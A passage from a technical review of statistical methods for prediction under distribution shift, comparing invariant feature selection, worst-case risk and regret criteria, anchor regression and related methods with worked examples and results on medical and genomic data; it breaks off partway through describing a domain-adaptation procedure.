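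The two main simulations used ten training and ten test environments with 100 observations each, and five repetitions. Both methods had the same error when the graphical condition held, as the theory predicts. When it failed, worst-case selection had an error of 1.079, only 0.022 lower, which is small compared with the variation between repetitions. A method that learns an invariant representation of the features matched that error. In four further simulations with different graphs, worst-case selection always had a lower error than the surgery estimator, by 0.04 to 0.32, although anchor regression did slightly better than worst-case selection in one.

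The task on the Alzheimer's data was to predict a questionnaire score that measures how well patients manage everyday activities. The features were the volumes of 22 brain regions, along with demographic and genetic information. The environments were seven age groups, four for training and three for testing. In the learned graph, the hippocampus and two other brain regions were mutable. The graphical condition failed because the score, which represents disease severity, had an arrow to the medial temporal lobe, a stable region downstream of a mutable one.

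Worst-case selection chose six stable features and had a largest error of 0.890 across the test age groups, compared with eight stable features and 1.069 for selection by validation error. Across all candidate subsets in these data, the largest test-group error tended to be higher for subsets with a higher estimated worst-case error, but lower for subsets with a higher validation error.

This evidence is limited by the small data set, which had only 757 observations across seven groups and 27 in the smallest. The experiment was run three times, each with a different random choice of training groups, so one unusual group could account for much of the difference. The largest error among three age groups may also be far below the error under the worst possible change in the mutable brain regions.

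The search evaluated 25,307 equivalence classes in 42 hours. Liu and colleagues estimate that evaluating 2²⁵ subsets, about 34 million, would have taken 6.4 years. But 2²⁵ appears to be the number of subsets of all 25 features, including the three mutable ones. The 22 stable features have about 4.2 million subsets, which would take about 290 days at the same speed. The search still saves a lot of time, but by a factor of about 166 rather than 1,300.

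The test on mouse data was better replicated, with 45 random splits. The task was to predict the number of monocytes, a type of white blood cell, from the counts of five other cell types. The environments were normal mice and mice that each lacked one of 13 genes. Training used the normal mice and five of the gene deletions, and testing used the other deletions. Worst-case selection again had the lowest worst-case error, 0.952 compared with 1.071 for the surgery estimator. Its error also varied much less between test environments, with a standard deviation of 0.017 compared with 0.237.

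## Should one minimise worst-case risk or worst-case regret?

Minimizing worst-case risk can mean giving up a large gain to avoid a small loss. In the example of Kühne and colleagues, leaving out X1 avoids a loss of 1/12 but gives up a gain of 5/12. A user who finds this too cautious can minimize worst-case regret instead. Regret is a predictor's risk in an environment minus the risk of the best comparator there. If we compare the two predictors in the example only with each other, the one that uses X1 has a largest regret of 1/12, while the constant prediction has a largest regret of at least 5/12, so minimizing worst-case regret keeps X1.

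### Two criteria and two comparators

Let R(S, e) be the risk in environment e of the predictor based on subset S, and let R*(e) be the comparator's risk there. The two criteria choose from the candidate collection as follows:

- Worst-case risk picks the subset with the smallest maximum of R(S, e) over the environments.
- Worst-case regret picks the subset with the smallest maximum of R(S, e) − R*(e).

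R*(e) can be either the lowest risk of any candidate in e or the lowest risk that any predictor could reach in e, using all the features and full knowledge of that environment. With squared error, the second value is the average variance of Y that remains once all the features are known.

The criteria can disagree. In this table, regret is relative to the best candidate.

| | Environment A | Environment B | Maximum |
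|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of S1 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Risk of S2 | 10.5 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Regret of S1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Regret of S2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Minimising worst-case risk leads to S1, while minimising worst-case regret leads to S2. Y is hard to predict in A with either subset, so A determines the worst-case risk and the fourfold difference in B does not affect it.

If regret is measured against the best predictor of any kind, the choice depends on how much of the error in A is avoidable. If the lowest possible risks are 9.5 in A and 0.5 in B, the largest regrets are 3.5 for S1 and 1 for S2, so S2 wins again. But if a feature outside both subsets would reduce the lowest possible risk in A to 2, the largest regrets are 8 for S1 and 8.5 for S2, so S1 wins. With these numbers, S2 wins only if the lowest possible risk is more than 6.5 higher in A than in B.

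The appropriate criterion depends on the harm errors cause. A wrong drug dose does the same harm whether or not a better prediction was possible, which is a reason to minimise worst-case risk. Minimising worst-case regret is more suitable when some environments are noisier than others and the user wants to avoid only the errors that a better choice would have prevented.

When regret is measured against the best candidate, a candidate that nobody would choose can affect the choice between two others. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) give an example with three predictors in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. The small difference between the last two predictors in the first environment is set to 0.01 here.

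| Predictor | Risk in environment 1 | Risk in environment 2 | Largest regret | Largest regret without f1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | – |
| f2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Worst-case regret picks f2, although f3 is far better in the second environment and almost as good in the first. Worst-case risk picks f3, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. If we remove f1, worst-case regret also picks f3. So when a statistical test selects the candidate subsets, one wrongly accepted subset can change how worst-case regret ranks the others, even if it is never chosen itself.

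### When the two criteria agree

The reversal cannot happen among invariant subsets if the stable blanket is one of the candidates. In graphs without cycles or hidden variables, the stable blanket has the lowest risk of any invariant subset in every environment, so it has zero regret and the lowest worst-case risk. In linear models with constant noise, the criteria agree even without the stable blanket, because each invariant subset's risk is the same in every environment.

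The choice of criterion matters when the test has rejected the stable blanket or accepted an unstable subset, or when hidden variables produce several stable frontiers, each of which predicts best in some environments.

No published method appears to rank invariant subsets by worst-case regret. The closest method is invariant risk minimization, which learns a transformation of the features instead of selecting a subset. Agarwal and Zhang point out that one version minimizes the pooled risk subject to a limit on the regret in each training environment.

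The criteria can also agree when regret is measured against the best predictor of any kind. The adversarial theorem allows the features outside an invariant subset S to change in any way, so in some environments one of them is a nearly exact copy of Y. The lowest possible risk there is close to zero, so the regret of the predictor based on S is almost its entire risk. We can turn a left-out feature into such a copy in any environment without affecting the features in S or their relation to Y, so the predictor's largest regret equals its largest risk.

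A continuous predictor that uses the left-out features cannot do better, because the copy of Y in those features may be too faint to affect its output. If X2 equals Y divided by a million, a fixed continuous predictor gives practically the same output as if X2 were constant, so it predicts no better than the best function of the features in S. The comparator is chosen for each environment, so it can multiply X2 by a million to recover Y. This argument needs a left-out feature with continuous values, since a yes-or-no feature cannot contain such a faint copy. The predictor based on S thus minimizes both worst-case risk and worst-case regret, so switching to regret does not make the choice less cautious when the family of environments is this broad.

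### Minimax regret optimization

Agarwal and Zhang developed worst-case regret into a general learning method. The user supplies a set of weightings of the training data, each representing a possible test distribution. The method searches a class of models, such as all linear functions, for the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret on each test distribution is measured against the best model in the class for that distribution. The standard alternative, distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the worst-case risk over the same distributions.

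Noise can mislead the standard method of minimising worst-case risk. In a small example, one distribution always produces 0.1, the other is a fair coin with values 0 and 1, and the only models are the constant predictions 0.3 and 0.6. Minimising worst-case risk selects 0.6, which has a worst-case risk of 0.26 compared with 0.29 for 0.3, because the coin adds a variance of 0.25 to the error of any prediction. Minimising worst-case regret selects 0.3, which has a largest regret of 0.03 compared with 0.21 for 0.6, because 0.6 is far from 0.1.

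The main guarantee assumes that the loss is bounded and changes smoothly with the prediction, and that no weight exceeds some B. With high probability, the fitted model's regret is then at most the smallest achievable worst-case regret plus an estimation error of order B/√n, simultaneously for every listed test distribution, where n is the number of observations. With squared error and a model class closed under averaging, the estimation error falls to order B/n if some model has almost no regret under all the distributions.

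The corresponding guarantee for distributionally robust optimization limits risk rather than regret. Suppose the test distributions are Gaussian with the same mean but different variances. Minimax regret guarantees a risk close to the variance of each distribution, whereas the robust guarantee only keeps the risk below about the largest variance. Agarwal and Zhang also construct a problem where the robust method's estimation error shrinks no faster than about 1/√n, even though the conditions for the faster rate hold. Regret is easier to estimate because much of the noise cancels when we subtract one model's error from another's.

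The method treats the problem as a repeated game. One player fits a model to the reweighted data, and the other shifts weight towards the distributions where that model's regret is highest. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of distributions, so a long list of possible shifts makes the method slow.

Minimax regret protects only against the distributions the user lists. With several training environments, the natural list is the environments themselves. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's largest regret over the training environments is also its largest regret over all mixtures of them. In the running example, training environments with c = −1 and c = 1 give a guarantee for any mixture of the two, but not for c = 4. The paper does not assume that any invariant subset exists, so its method has no basis for extrapolating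 beyond the training environments.

Regret can be the better training criterion even for a user who cares about risk. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) reports an experiment on compressing data to a few dimensions, where the risk is reconstruction error and the amount of added noise differed between training environments. Minimizing worst-case regret approximately recovered the solution for noiseless data. Minimizing worst-case reconstruction error led to a higher worst-case reconstruction error on clean data than minimizing worst-case regret did.

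A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) considers a simulated mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In training, the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always goes there earns nearly the maximum average reward. The paper proves that training for average reward can produce such a mouse, while minimizing worst-case regret rules it out, because the mouse has high regret in any maze where the cheese is elsewhere. Maximizing worst-case reward does not give the same protection if some mazes offer little reward to any agent, because those mazes then determine the worst case, as environment A does in the table above.

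In the experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust but still failed in some cases. The main proof assumes that the agent can see which maze it is in. A predictor usually cannot observe a shift such as c directly, so some regret may be unavoidable.

### Several sources and the reward-based alternative

Worst-case regret can be hard to compute when the user has several sources of data and some knowledge of how the new environment combines them. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, assume that the distribution of Y given the features in the new environment is a mixture of those in the sources. If any mixture is possible, finding the minimax-regret predictor is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves easily. If the user knows that the mixture weights lie in a smaller convex set, the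 problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose to maximize the worst-case *reward*, defined as the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting zero:

reward = E[Y²] − E[(Y − prediction)²].

If Y has mean zero, this is the variance the predictor explains. The comparator is now a fixed prediction that needs no fitting, and the problem remains a quadratic programme for any convex set of mixture weights.

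The choice of comparator also changes the solution. Suppose there are two sources and one feature X with mean 0 and variance 1. Y equals X plus noise in the first source and 3X plus noise in the second. The table shows the slope that each criterion selects.

| Criterion | Both noise variances 1 | Noise variances 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case squared error | 2 | 2.75 |
| Worst-case regret | 2 | 2 |
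| Worst-case reward | 1 | 1 |

More noise in the second source pulls the squared-error solution towards that source's slope but doesn't change the regret or reward solutions. The regret solution is the midpoint between the two sources' slopes. The reward solution is the slope closest to zero, because the first source has the smallest possible gain and so determines the worst case. If the slopes were −1 and 3, the reward solution would be zero, which drops the feature.

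Maximising worst-case reward is similar in spirit to selecting invariant features. Wang and colleagues describe sources that share the effect of one feature, while the effect of a second feature varies around zero. The reward-based predictor keeps the shared effect and removes the varying one, so it can discard an effect that would have been very useful in the new environment. If that environment may be any mixture of the sources, minimising worst-case regret is also tractable, so computation alone is no reason to prefer reward.

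### Shifts of limited size

Regret corrects for noise that no predictor could avoid, but not for an unrealistically broad family of environments. If shifts have a known maximum size, the user can minimise worst-case risk over shifts up to that size.

In the running example, suppose c can take any value between −C and C. If a linear predictor gives X2 the weight b, the shift adds at most b²C² to its squared error. For the worst case, X2 is therefore equivalent to a reading of Y whose error variance is 1 + C² instead of 1. The best weights are inversely proportional to the error variances, so X2 gets 1/(3 + 2C²), and X1 and X3 each get (1 + C²)/(3 + 2C²). The worst-case risk is

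(1 + C²)/(3 + 2C²),

which is always below the stable blanket's 1/2.

| Largest shift C | Best weight on X2 | Worst-case error of best linear predictor | Stable blanket | Full set trained at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.5 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.455 | 0.5 | 0.778 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.486 | 0.5 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.498 | 0.5 | 11.4 |

None of the eight subset regressions trained at c = 0 is optimal for any positive C, because each gives X2 either no weight or too much. But the optimal predictor's advantage over the stable blanket shrinks from 20 percent at C = 1 to 3 percent at C = 4. A user who is unsure of C risks little by leaving X2 out and much more by keeping it at full weight.

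Minimising worst-case regret against the best predictor of any kind gives the same weights as minimising worst-case risk. A predictor that knew c could subtract it from X2 and reach an error of 1/3 in every environment, so regret is risk minus 1/3. If the user can only choose among the eight subset regressions, and regret is measured against the best of them, the two criteria disagree over a narrow range of C. As C grows, the choice switches from the full set to the stable blanket at C = 1.22 under worst-case risk and at C = 1.73 under worst-case regret. At C = 1.5, for example, the full set has a worst-case error of 0.58 but a largest regret of only 0.08, while the stable blanket has a regret of 0.17 when c = 0.

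Anchor regression, which appeared in several of the earlier experiments, finds the best weights for bounded shifts from data. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, split each residual into two parts: the mean residual of its environment and the deviation from that mean. The method then minimizes

average squared deviation + γ · average squared environment mean.

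In anchor regression, the user chooses γ, which sets the penalty for errors that differ systematically between environments. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear models, the penalised loss equals the worst-case risk over shifts in the same directions as the training shifts, up to √γ times their strength. In the running example with equally large training environments at c = −τ and c = τ, anchor regression gives X2 a weight of 1/(3 + 2γτ²), which is the best weight when C = √γ·τ.

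Ordinary least squares is the case γ = 1, so it is optimal for shifts as large as those in training. As γ grows, the weight on X2 goes to zero and the predictor approaches the regression on the stable blanket. Anchor regression therefore offers a range of compromises between pooling and invariance, whereas subset selection has to keep or drop each feature.

In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a compromise can perform better than both extremes. Y equals X plus the effect of a hidden variable that also influences X, and the training environments shift X by −1 or 1. The table gives the mean squared error implied by their equations.

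| Predictor | Slope on X | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Causal effect | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal effect has the same error whatever the shift, but it is the best of the three only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. In a second example, where the hidden variable itself shifts, the causal effect has a higher error than least squares and anchor regression at every shift size.

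Anchor regression cannot protect against a shift in a direction that never occurred in training, and the training data do not determine how large γ should be, which is why it failed in the simulations of Pfister and colleagues. Its guarantee also covers only shifts in the variables' values, so it would not cover a change in how strongly Y affects X2.

### What caution costs on real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, provide the broadest evidence on how often real shifts are large enough to justify caution. They studied 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has training domains and a separate test domain. For each one, they used published research and expert advice to sort the features into overlapping groups:

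- *causal* features, which almost certainly influence the target and are unlikely to be influenced by it
- *arguably causal* features, which include the causal ones and others that plausibly influence the target
- *anti-causal* features, which the target almost certainly influences (identified in five tasks)

Education and former smoking are causal for diabetes, obesity is arguably causal, and high blood pressure is anti-causal. The causal group is often small. For predicting hospital deaths, it has 5 of 7,491 features.

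They trained about 42,000 models, using methods from tree ensembles to neural networks. They tuned the models only on the training domains, then measured accuracy in the training domains and the test domain.

In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and test domains, up to statistical error. Models using the arguably causal features came second, and those using the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the causal models often did little more than predict the most common label.

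In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between domains with all the features than with only the causal ones. The causal features had a smaller drop only for hospital deaths, where the model predicted the most common label. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the test domain in all five tasks that had them. This fits the theory of the stable blanket, which keeps stable effects of Y.

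Methods designed to find invariant relations did not improve on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. This held for invariant risk minimization and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them. Invariant causal prediction returned a non-empty set of causes in only one of six tasks.

The study mainly compares causal features with all features, so it does not directly test the stable blanket or subset search. In a further check more relevant to those methods, Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random feature subsets per task. Only a few significantly outperformed the full set, all in the task of predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause. But 500 subsets are a tiny sample when there are dozens of features. Each task also has a single test domain, so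 the results show how much performance is lost by being cautious under one actual shift, not what would happen under the worst possible one.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the selected features were often not invariant. In three tasks with especially large gaps between the causal and full models, many features labelled causal or arguably causal were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains, while for many non-causal features that relation hardly changed. They suspect wrong labels or hidden common causes. On this view, the experiment's causal labels are a poor guide to stability, and the full model did well because it had more stable features to use.

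The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict causal theory, but that its assumptions rarely hold in such data. They conclude that supporters of causal methods should produce real benchmarks where the methods succeed. Machlanski and colleagues offer only a simulation. Its target depends on a causal feature with a fixed effect and on other features whose effects are multiplied by s, with s = 1 in training. Using all the features is better when s stays at 1 in the test data, but using the causal feature alone is better when s becomes −1.

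If the features are independent, the full model's extra error is proportional to (1 − s)² and the causal model's is proportional to s². The full model is therefore better whenever s is above 1/2, so leaving out the unstable features reduces the error only if their effects lose more than half their strength. The simulation shows the danger of unstable features in general, rather than of non-causal features in particular, because its unstable features appear in the equation for the target and so act as causes too.

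A significance test for invariance does not use this threshold. With enough data, it rejects a subset for any instability, however small. In the running example with training shifts of ±0.5, a large sample would lead the subset search to drop X2. The pooled regression on all three features would still predict better for any new shift up to 1.41, almost three times the size of the training shifts.

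Caution is more likely to help when a known change in procedure can break a strong correlation. Nastl and Hardt point to earlier research suggesting that causal methods help to predict deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and to predict hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

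## Can training environments show which subsets will stay invariant?

A subset can pass an invariance test in training and still fail in a new environment. The test may have had too little data to detect that the subset was unstable across the training environments. Or the subset may have been invariant in all of them, but the new environment has a kind of shift that none of them had. More samples from the same environments reduce only the risk of missing existing instability.

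The running example has a feature of each type. The constant c moves X2 in training, so a test with enough data rejects every subset that contains X2. Nothing moves X3 in training, so no amount of training data can show how {X1, X3} would perform if the equation for X3 shifted later.

### How much data a small shift needs

Suppose the two training environments have c = −τ and c = τ. By a rough calculation, a test at the 5 percent level needs about 12/τ² observations per environment to have an 80 percent chance of rejecting the full set. This is about 50 observations at τ = 0.5, 1,200 at τ = 0.1 and 120,000 at τ = 0.01. Missing a shift this small can do harm because c may be much larger in the new environment, though it would do little if c stayed small.

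Patel derives a more general version of this relation. Patel represents the distribution of Y given a subset as an operator called a conditional mean embedding, which maps each value of the features to a summary of the distribution of Y at that value. With a suitable kernel, the summary captures the whole distribution. The discrepancy of a subset is the sum of the squared distances between each environment's operator and the average operator. If the environments cover the same range of feature values, the discrepancy is zero exactly when the subset is invariant.

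Invariant subsets can be found from data only if every other subset has a discrepancy of at least some margin. The required sample size grows at least in proportion to one over that margin. Because the discrepancy is squared, halving a small shift at least quadruples the required sample size. If the estimation error shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, halving the shift multiplies the required sample size by 16.

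Patel's simulations show how often a test makes mistakes when the sample is smaller than required. With eight features and three parents, the test accepted the parent set and rejected every smaller subset in three of eight models at 500 observations, and in seven of eight at 2,000. A harder simulation had 1,000 features and four parents, and first reduced the features to ten. The test accepted an average of 25 of the 210 four-feature subsets at 500 observations and four at 2,000, although at most one, the parent set, is invariant.

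A test can also be much better at detecting a missing parent than an unstable child. In a comparison with 2,000 observations, the test that Patel adopted rejected every subset that lacked a parent, but it rejected the parents plus a shifted child only 28 percent of the time. This does little harm to Patel's rule, which returns the smallest accepted subset, but it is a serious problem for the subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which tends to choose wrongly accepted subsets.

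Larger shifts are easier to detect, but they can leave the environments with few feature values in common. If one hospital treats only children and another only adults, we cannot compare their patients at the same age. One of the tests in Patel's comparison rejected the true parents almost every time, because the features nearly determined which environment an observation came from.

### When the observed environments are enough

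Pfister and colleagues state a condition under which the training environments suffice for all later ones. They give each possible intervention its own variable, with arrows into the equations it can change. Later environments may change those equations but must keep the same graph and leave the equation for Y alone. Under faithfulness, the training environments suffice if the following holds for every subset S:

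If the mean of Y given S is the same in all training environments, then Y is independent of every intervention variable given S.

Any instability that a later intervention could cause must already appear in training as a change in the mean of Y given S.

The training shifts can be smaller than the later ones. If only c can change in the running example, two different training values of c are enough to identify {X1, X3} as safe, even if c is 1,000 in the new environment. But if the equation for X3 can also change, the condition fails, because no training environment changed that equation. The training data look the same in both cases, so a user needs other knowledge, such as how X3 is measured, to judge whether its equation could change.

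### The smallest invariant subsets

Even ideal environments leave several invariant subsets, but Patel proves that they can single out the parents of Y as the only minimal invariant set, meaning an invariant set with no smaller invariant set inside it. This requires the two conditions from the first section. The environments must disturb every subset that contains a descendant of Y (descendant activation) and every subset that lacks a parent of Y (parent activation).

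For descendant activation, it is generally enough that some environment intervenes on the path from Y to each descendant. For parent activation, some environment must shift each parent relative to the other parents, and the effect on Y must not cancel out. This effect can disappear if Y levels off at high values, because a shift in one parent may push Y into the flat region, where the other parents no longer affect it. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives similar conditions and also requires that the effects of leaving out an invariant feature and including a spurious one not cancel each other.

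When Patel removed parent activation from a simulation, the average overlap between the intersection of the accepted subsets and the true parents fell from 0.41 to 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. The intersection was usually close to empty, so the rule failed by selecting too few features.

Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, study cases with several minimal invariant sets. Suppose the environments shift two features A and B, which both cause C, and C is the only parent of Y. Then {C} and {A, B} are both minimal, and their intersection is empty. Mogensen and colleagues instead take the union of the minimal sets, which here is {A, B, C}. They prove that the union is invariant and contains only ancestors of Y (its direct and indirect causes). In this example, the union is also safer than {A, B}, because a later intervention on C would make {A, B} unstable but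 not {A, B, C}.

The union still cannot include a parent if the environments gave no evidence of its importance. In the running example with X1 unshifted, the empty set is invariant, so it is the only minimal set and the union is empty.

The union also depends more heavily on the test than the intersection does. If the test accepts too many subsets, their intersection can only shrink. But once X1 shifts, a test that wrongly accepts {X2} adds X2 to the union. Unlike the guarantee for the intersection, the guarantee for the union therefore requires enough data to reject the unstable subsets.

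Mogensen and colleagues also show that, with unlimited data, the intersection contains a parent of Y exactly when the environments shift that parent directly or it directly causes a shifted ancestor of Y. An experimenter with a tentative graph can use this rule to decide where to intervene next. In the four-feature model of Zhang and colleagues, C meets neither condition, which is why the intersection contained only A.

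### Predicting when several models fit the data

If new kinds of shift are possible, several causal models may fit the training data equally well but imply different errors in the new environment. The worst-case risk is then only partially identified, meaning that the data narrow it to a range of values. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, propose choosing the predictor whose worst-case risk is lowest under the least favourable of these models.

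They work with a linear model:

- X = A + η
- Y = βᵀX + ξ

Here A is the shift, which varies between environments, and β contains the causal effects of the features on Y. The noise terms η and ξ have the same distribution in every environment and are independent of A. They may depend on each other, for example if a hidden variable affects both X and Y. One training environment has no shift and serves as the reference.

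Subtracting the average of XY in the reference environment from its average in a shifted one leaves E[AAᵀ]β. This reveals β only along the directions in which the features shifted. The rest of β could be anything, so Kostin and colleagues assume that the length of β is at most some constant C. For a predictor with weights b, the largest worst-case risk that is consistent with the training data is then

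R₀(b) + γ(b − β_S)ᵀM(b − β_S) + γ′(K + ‖b_U‖)².

R₀(b) is the risk in the reference environment. The second term covers shifts in directions seen in training. Here β_S is the identified part of β, M describes the shifts and γ sets their strength. The third term covers shifts of strength γ′ in new directions, where b_U is the part of b in those directions and K = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²) is the largest possible length of the unidentified part of β.

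The running example shows where the third term comes from. Suppose c can shift without limit, so X2 gets no weight, and X3 can shift for the first time, by up to d. Let X3 have weight b and X1 have weight 1 − b. If X3 is an effect of Y, a shift of d adds b²d² to the error. But the training data also fit a model in which X3 causes Y with some effect a, and hidden influences account for the rest of their correlation. In that model, the same shift moves Y by ad and the prediction by bd, which adds (a − b)²d² to the error. If a can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the worst case adds (1 + b)²d². The table gives the resulting worst-case errors.

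| Largest shift d in X3 | Best weight on X3 | Best predictor | (X1 + X3)/2 | X1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.00 | 9.50 | 5.00 |

Once d reaches 1, the best choice is to ignore X3. A user who knew that X3 was an effect of Y would always give it some weight, and could reduce the worst-case error at d = 2 from 5 to 0.83. Most of the error in the last row therefore comes from not knowing the causal structure.

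Kostin and colleagues prove that no linear predictor can avoid the γ′K² part of the risk, so the best achievable worst-case risk grows without limit as the new shifts get stronger. Once those shifts exceed a certain strength, the best predictor gives no weight to the new directions. Its worst-case risk is then γ′K² plus the lowest worst-case risk over the seen shifts among predictors that ignore those directions.

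Existing robust methods, such as anchor regression and DRIG (Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients), are designed only for stronger versions of the training shifts. DRIG extends anchor regression to shifts in variance. Both leave some weight on the new directions, so their risk usually grows faster than K² per unit of γ′. They are optimal only in the limit of very small new shifts.

Protecting against a shift seen in training can increase the damage from a new one. In the running example, pooled least squares trained at c = −1 and c = 1 gives X3 a weight of 0.4, so a shift in X3 adds up to 1.96d². Anchor regression with a large penalty removes the weight from X2 and raises the weight on X3 to 0.5, so the same shift adds up to 2.25d².

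Newer methods still need an assumption to replace the missing environments. The guarantee in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) covers only new environments whose second moments, which reflect means, variances and correlations, stay within limits set by the training environments. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) create artificial environments by reweighting data from a single source. They look for a predictor that has the same average squared error at every predicted value, as the causal predictor does in their model. This requirement would not help in the running example, because the data are Gaussian and so all eight subset regressions satisfy it within one environment. Yang and colleagues need a further condition to identify the causal predictor.

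### A test on gene expression

Kostin and colleagues tested their method on measurements from single human cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time. They predicted each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined 10,691 untreated cells with 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes was suppressed. The test data mixed new cells in which that same gene was suppressed with cells in which one of the other two predictor genes was suppressed.

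Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when the test data contained only the intervention seen in training. When a third or more of the test cells came from unseen interventions, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the new method did best. Its advantage grew with the share of unseen interventions, and its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger.

The ranking matches the theory, but part of the gain may come from shrinkage. The third term of the risk pulls some weights towards zero, much as ridge regression does to all of them. The comparison did not include ridge regression, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from knowing which directions are new. The user must also choose C, which sets the amount of caution, without help from the training data.

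### Training environments that break the assumption

So far we have assumed that at least one subset is invariant in all training environments. This assumption can fail if even one environment has faulty records or affects Y directly. In the second case, *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) recommends modelling the environment's effect instead of searching for invariance. Its random-intercept model, which gives each environment its own baseline, predicted better than invariance methods in all the paper's experiments. This model suits environments that differ mainly in their baseline.

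*Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (Knight, Jobe and Duan, 2025) also gives each environment its own intercept, but requires the selected features to have the same effects in all of them. Its method, FILM, minimises the average prediction loss plus a penalty. The penalty is large if the prediction errors in an environment are correlated with a selected feature, since this suggests that the feature's effect differs there.

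Robust-FILM replaces the averages over environments with medians, so a minority of bad environments has little influence. In simulations with two sound training environments and one corrupted one, FILM's typical estimation error was 5.385, which equals the length of the true coefficient vector, so FILM had evidently set every coefficient to zero. Robust-FILM's error was at most 0.10 in linear models, compared with about 0.04 for a regression that used only the invariant features and sound data.

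Using the median can hide an unstable feature, because the environment that reveals it can look like a corrupted one. Suppose X2 tracks Y in four training environments but is unrelated to it in a fifth. Averaging the penalty would count the fifth environment as evidence against X2, while taking the median would ignore it and keep X2. Robust-FILM is therefore a good choice when faulty data are more likely than a rare but genuine shift.

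### Predicting kidney failure

Knight and colleagues applied both methods to health records from All of Us, an American research programme. They used 51 features to predict end-stage renal disease, or complete kidney failure, in patients whose kidney function was already reduced. They treated each state as an environment, training on Pennsylvania, New York and Massachusetts and testing on Illinois and Texas. To imitate corrupted data, they added 338 patients from California and flipped each patient's outcome with probability one half, making the outcomes pure noise.

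The table gives the area under the ROC curve for each method.

| Training data | Test state | Pooled logistic regression | FILM | Robust-FILM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | Illinois | 0.779 | 0.837 | 0.831 |
| Three states | Texas | 0.691 | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| With corrupted California | Illinois | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.759 |
| With corrupted California | Texas | 0.513 | 0.607 | 0.748 |

The corrupted state greatly reduced FILM's accuracy because no feature can have the same non-zero effect on real outcomes and on coin flips. Robust-FILM lost much less accuracy. Without California, the two methods should perform almost identically because only two states were left for fitting (Massachusetts was used only for tuning), and the median of two numbers is their average.

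Only 33 patients in the two fitting states developed the disease, and only 16 in Texas. By a rough calculation, each Texas figure has a standard error of about 0.07, so FILM's lead over pooled regression on clean data could be due to chance. The gap between FILM and Robust-FILM on the corrupted data is more convincing, especially in Illinois, where it is 0.23. But random outcomes are an extreme form of corruption, and the test does not show how the method handles a state with subtler recording errors.

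The separate intercepts also limit the method's guarantees. In the running example, a change in c moves only the intercept of a regression that includes X2, so FILM would treat X2 as invariant. The area under the ROC curve does not detect this problem, because it measures how well a model ranks patients within a state, and the intercept does not affect the ranking. To predict probabilities in a new state, a hospital would need to estimate that state's intercept.

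## What can data from the new environment add?

A hospital that estimates its own intercept is already learning from the new environment. Many users have more data than that, perhaps a few dozen labelled examples, which include Y, or a large number of unlabelled ones, which contain only the features. They then need a subset that predicts well in this environment, rather than the one that is safest across all possible environments. If they have labels, a method should also do at least as well as a regression trained on those labelled examples alone.

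### Choosing a candidate with a few labels

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for linear regression. The analyst starts with a collection of candidate feature subsets, which always includes the full set of features, and fits one regression per subset to the training data.

The number of labels needed depends on each candidate's margin, which is its risk in the new environment minus the risk of the best candidate there. In the running example, suppose the candidates are the regressions on {X1, X3} and on all three features, with risks of 1/2 and 1/3 + c²/9. The margin between them is 0.06 at c = 1, zero at c = 1.22 and 1.6 at c = 4.

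The procedure has five steps, where d is the number of features and n the number of labels:

1. Split the labelled examples into two halves. Fit a regression on all the features to the first half, and call it the local regression.
2. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from the local regression's by more than a mean squared distance of order d/n. If none remain, return the local regression.
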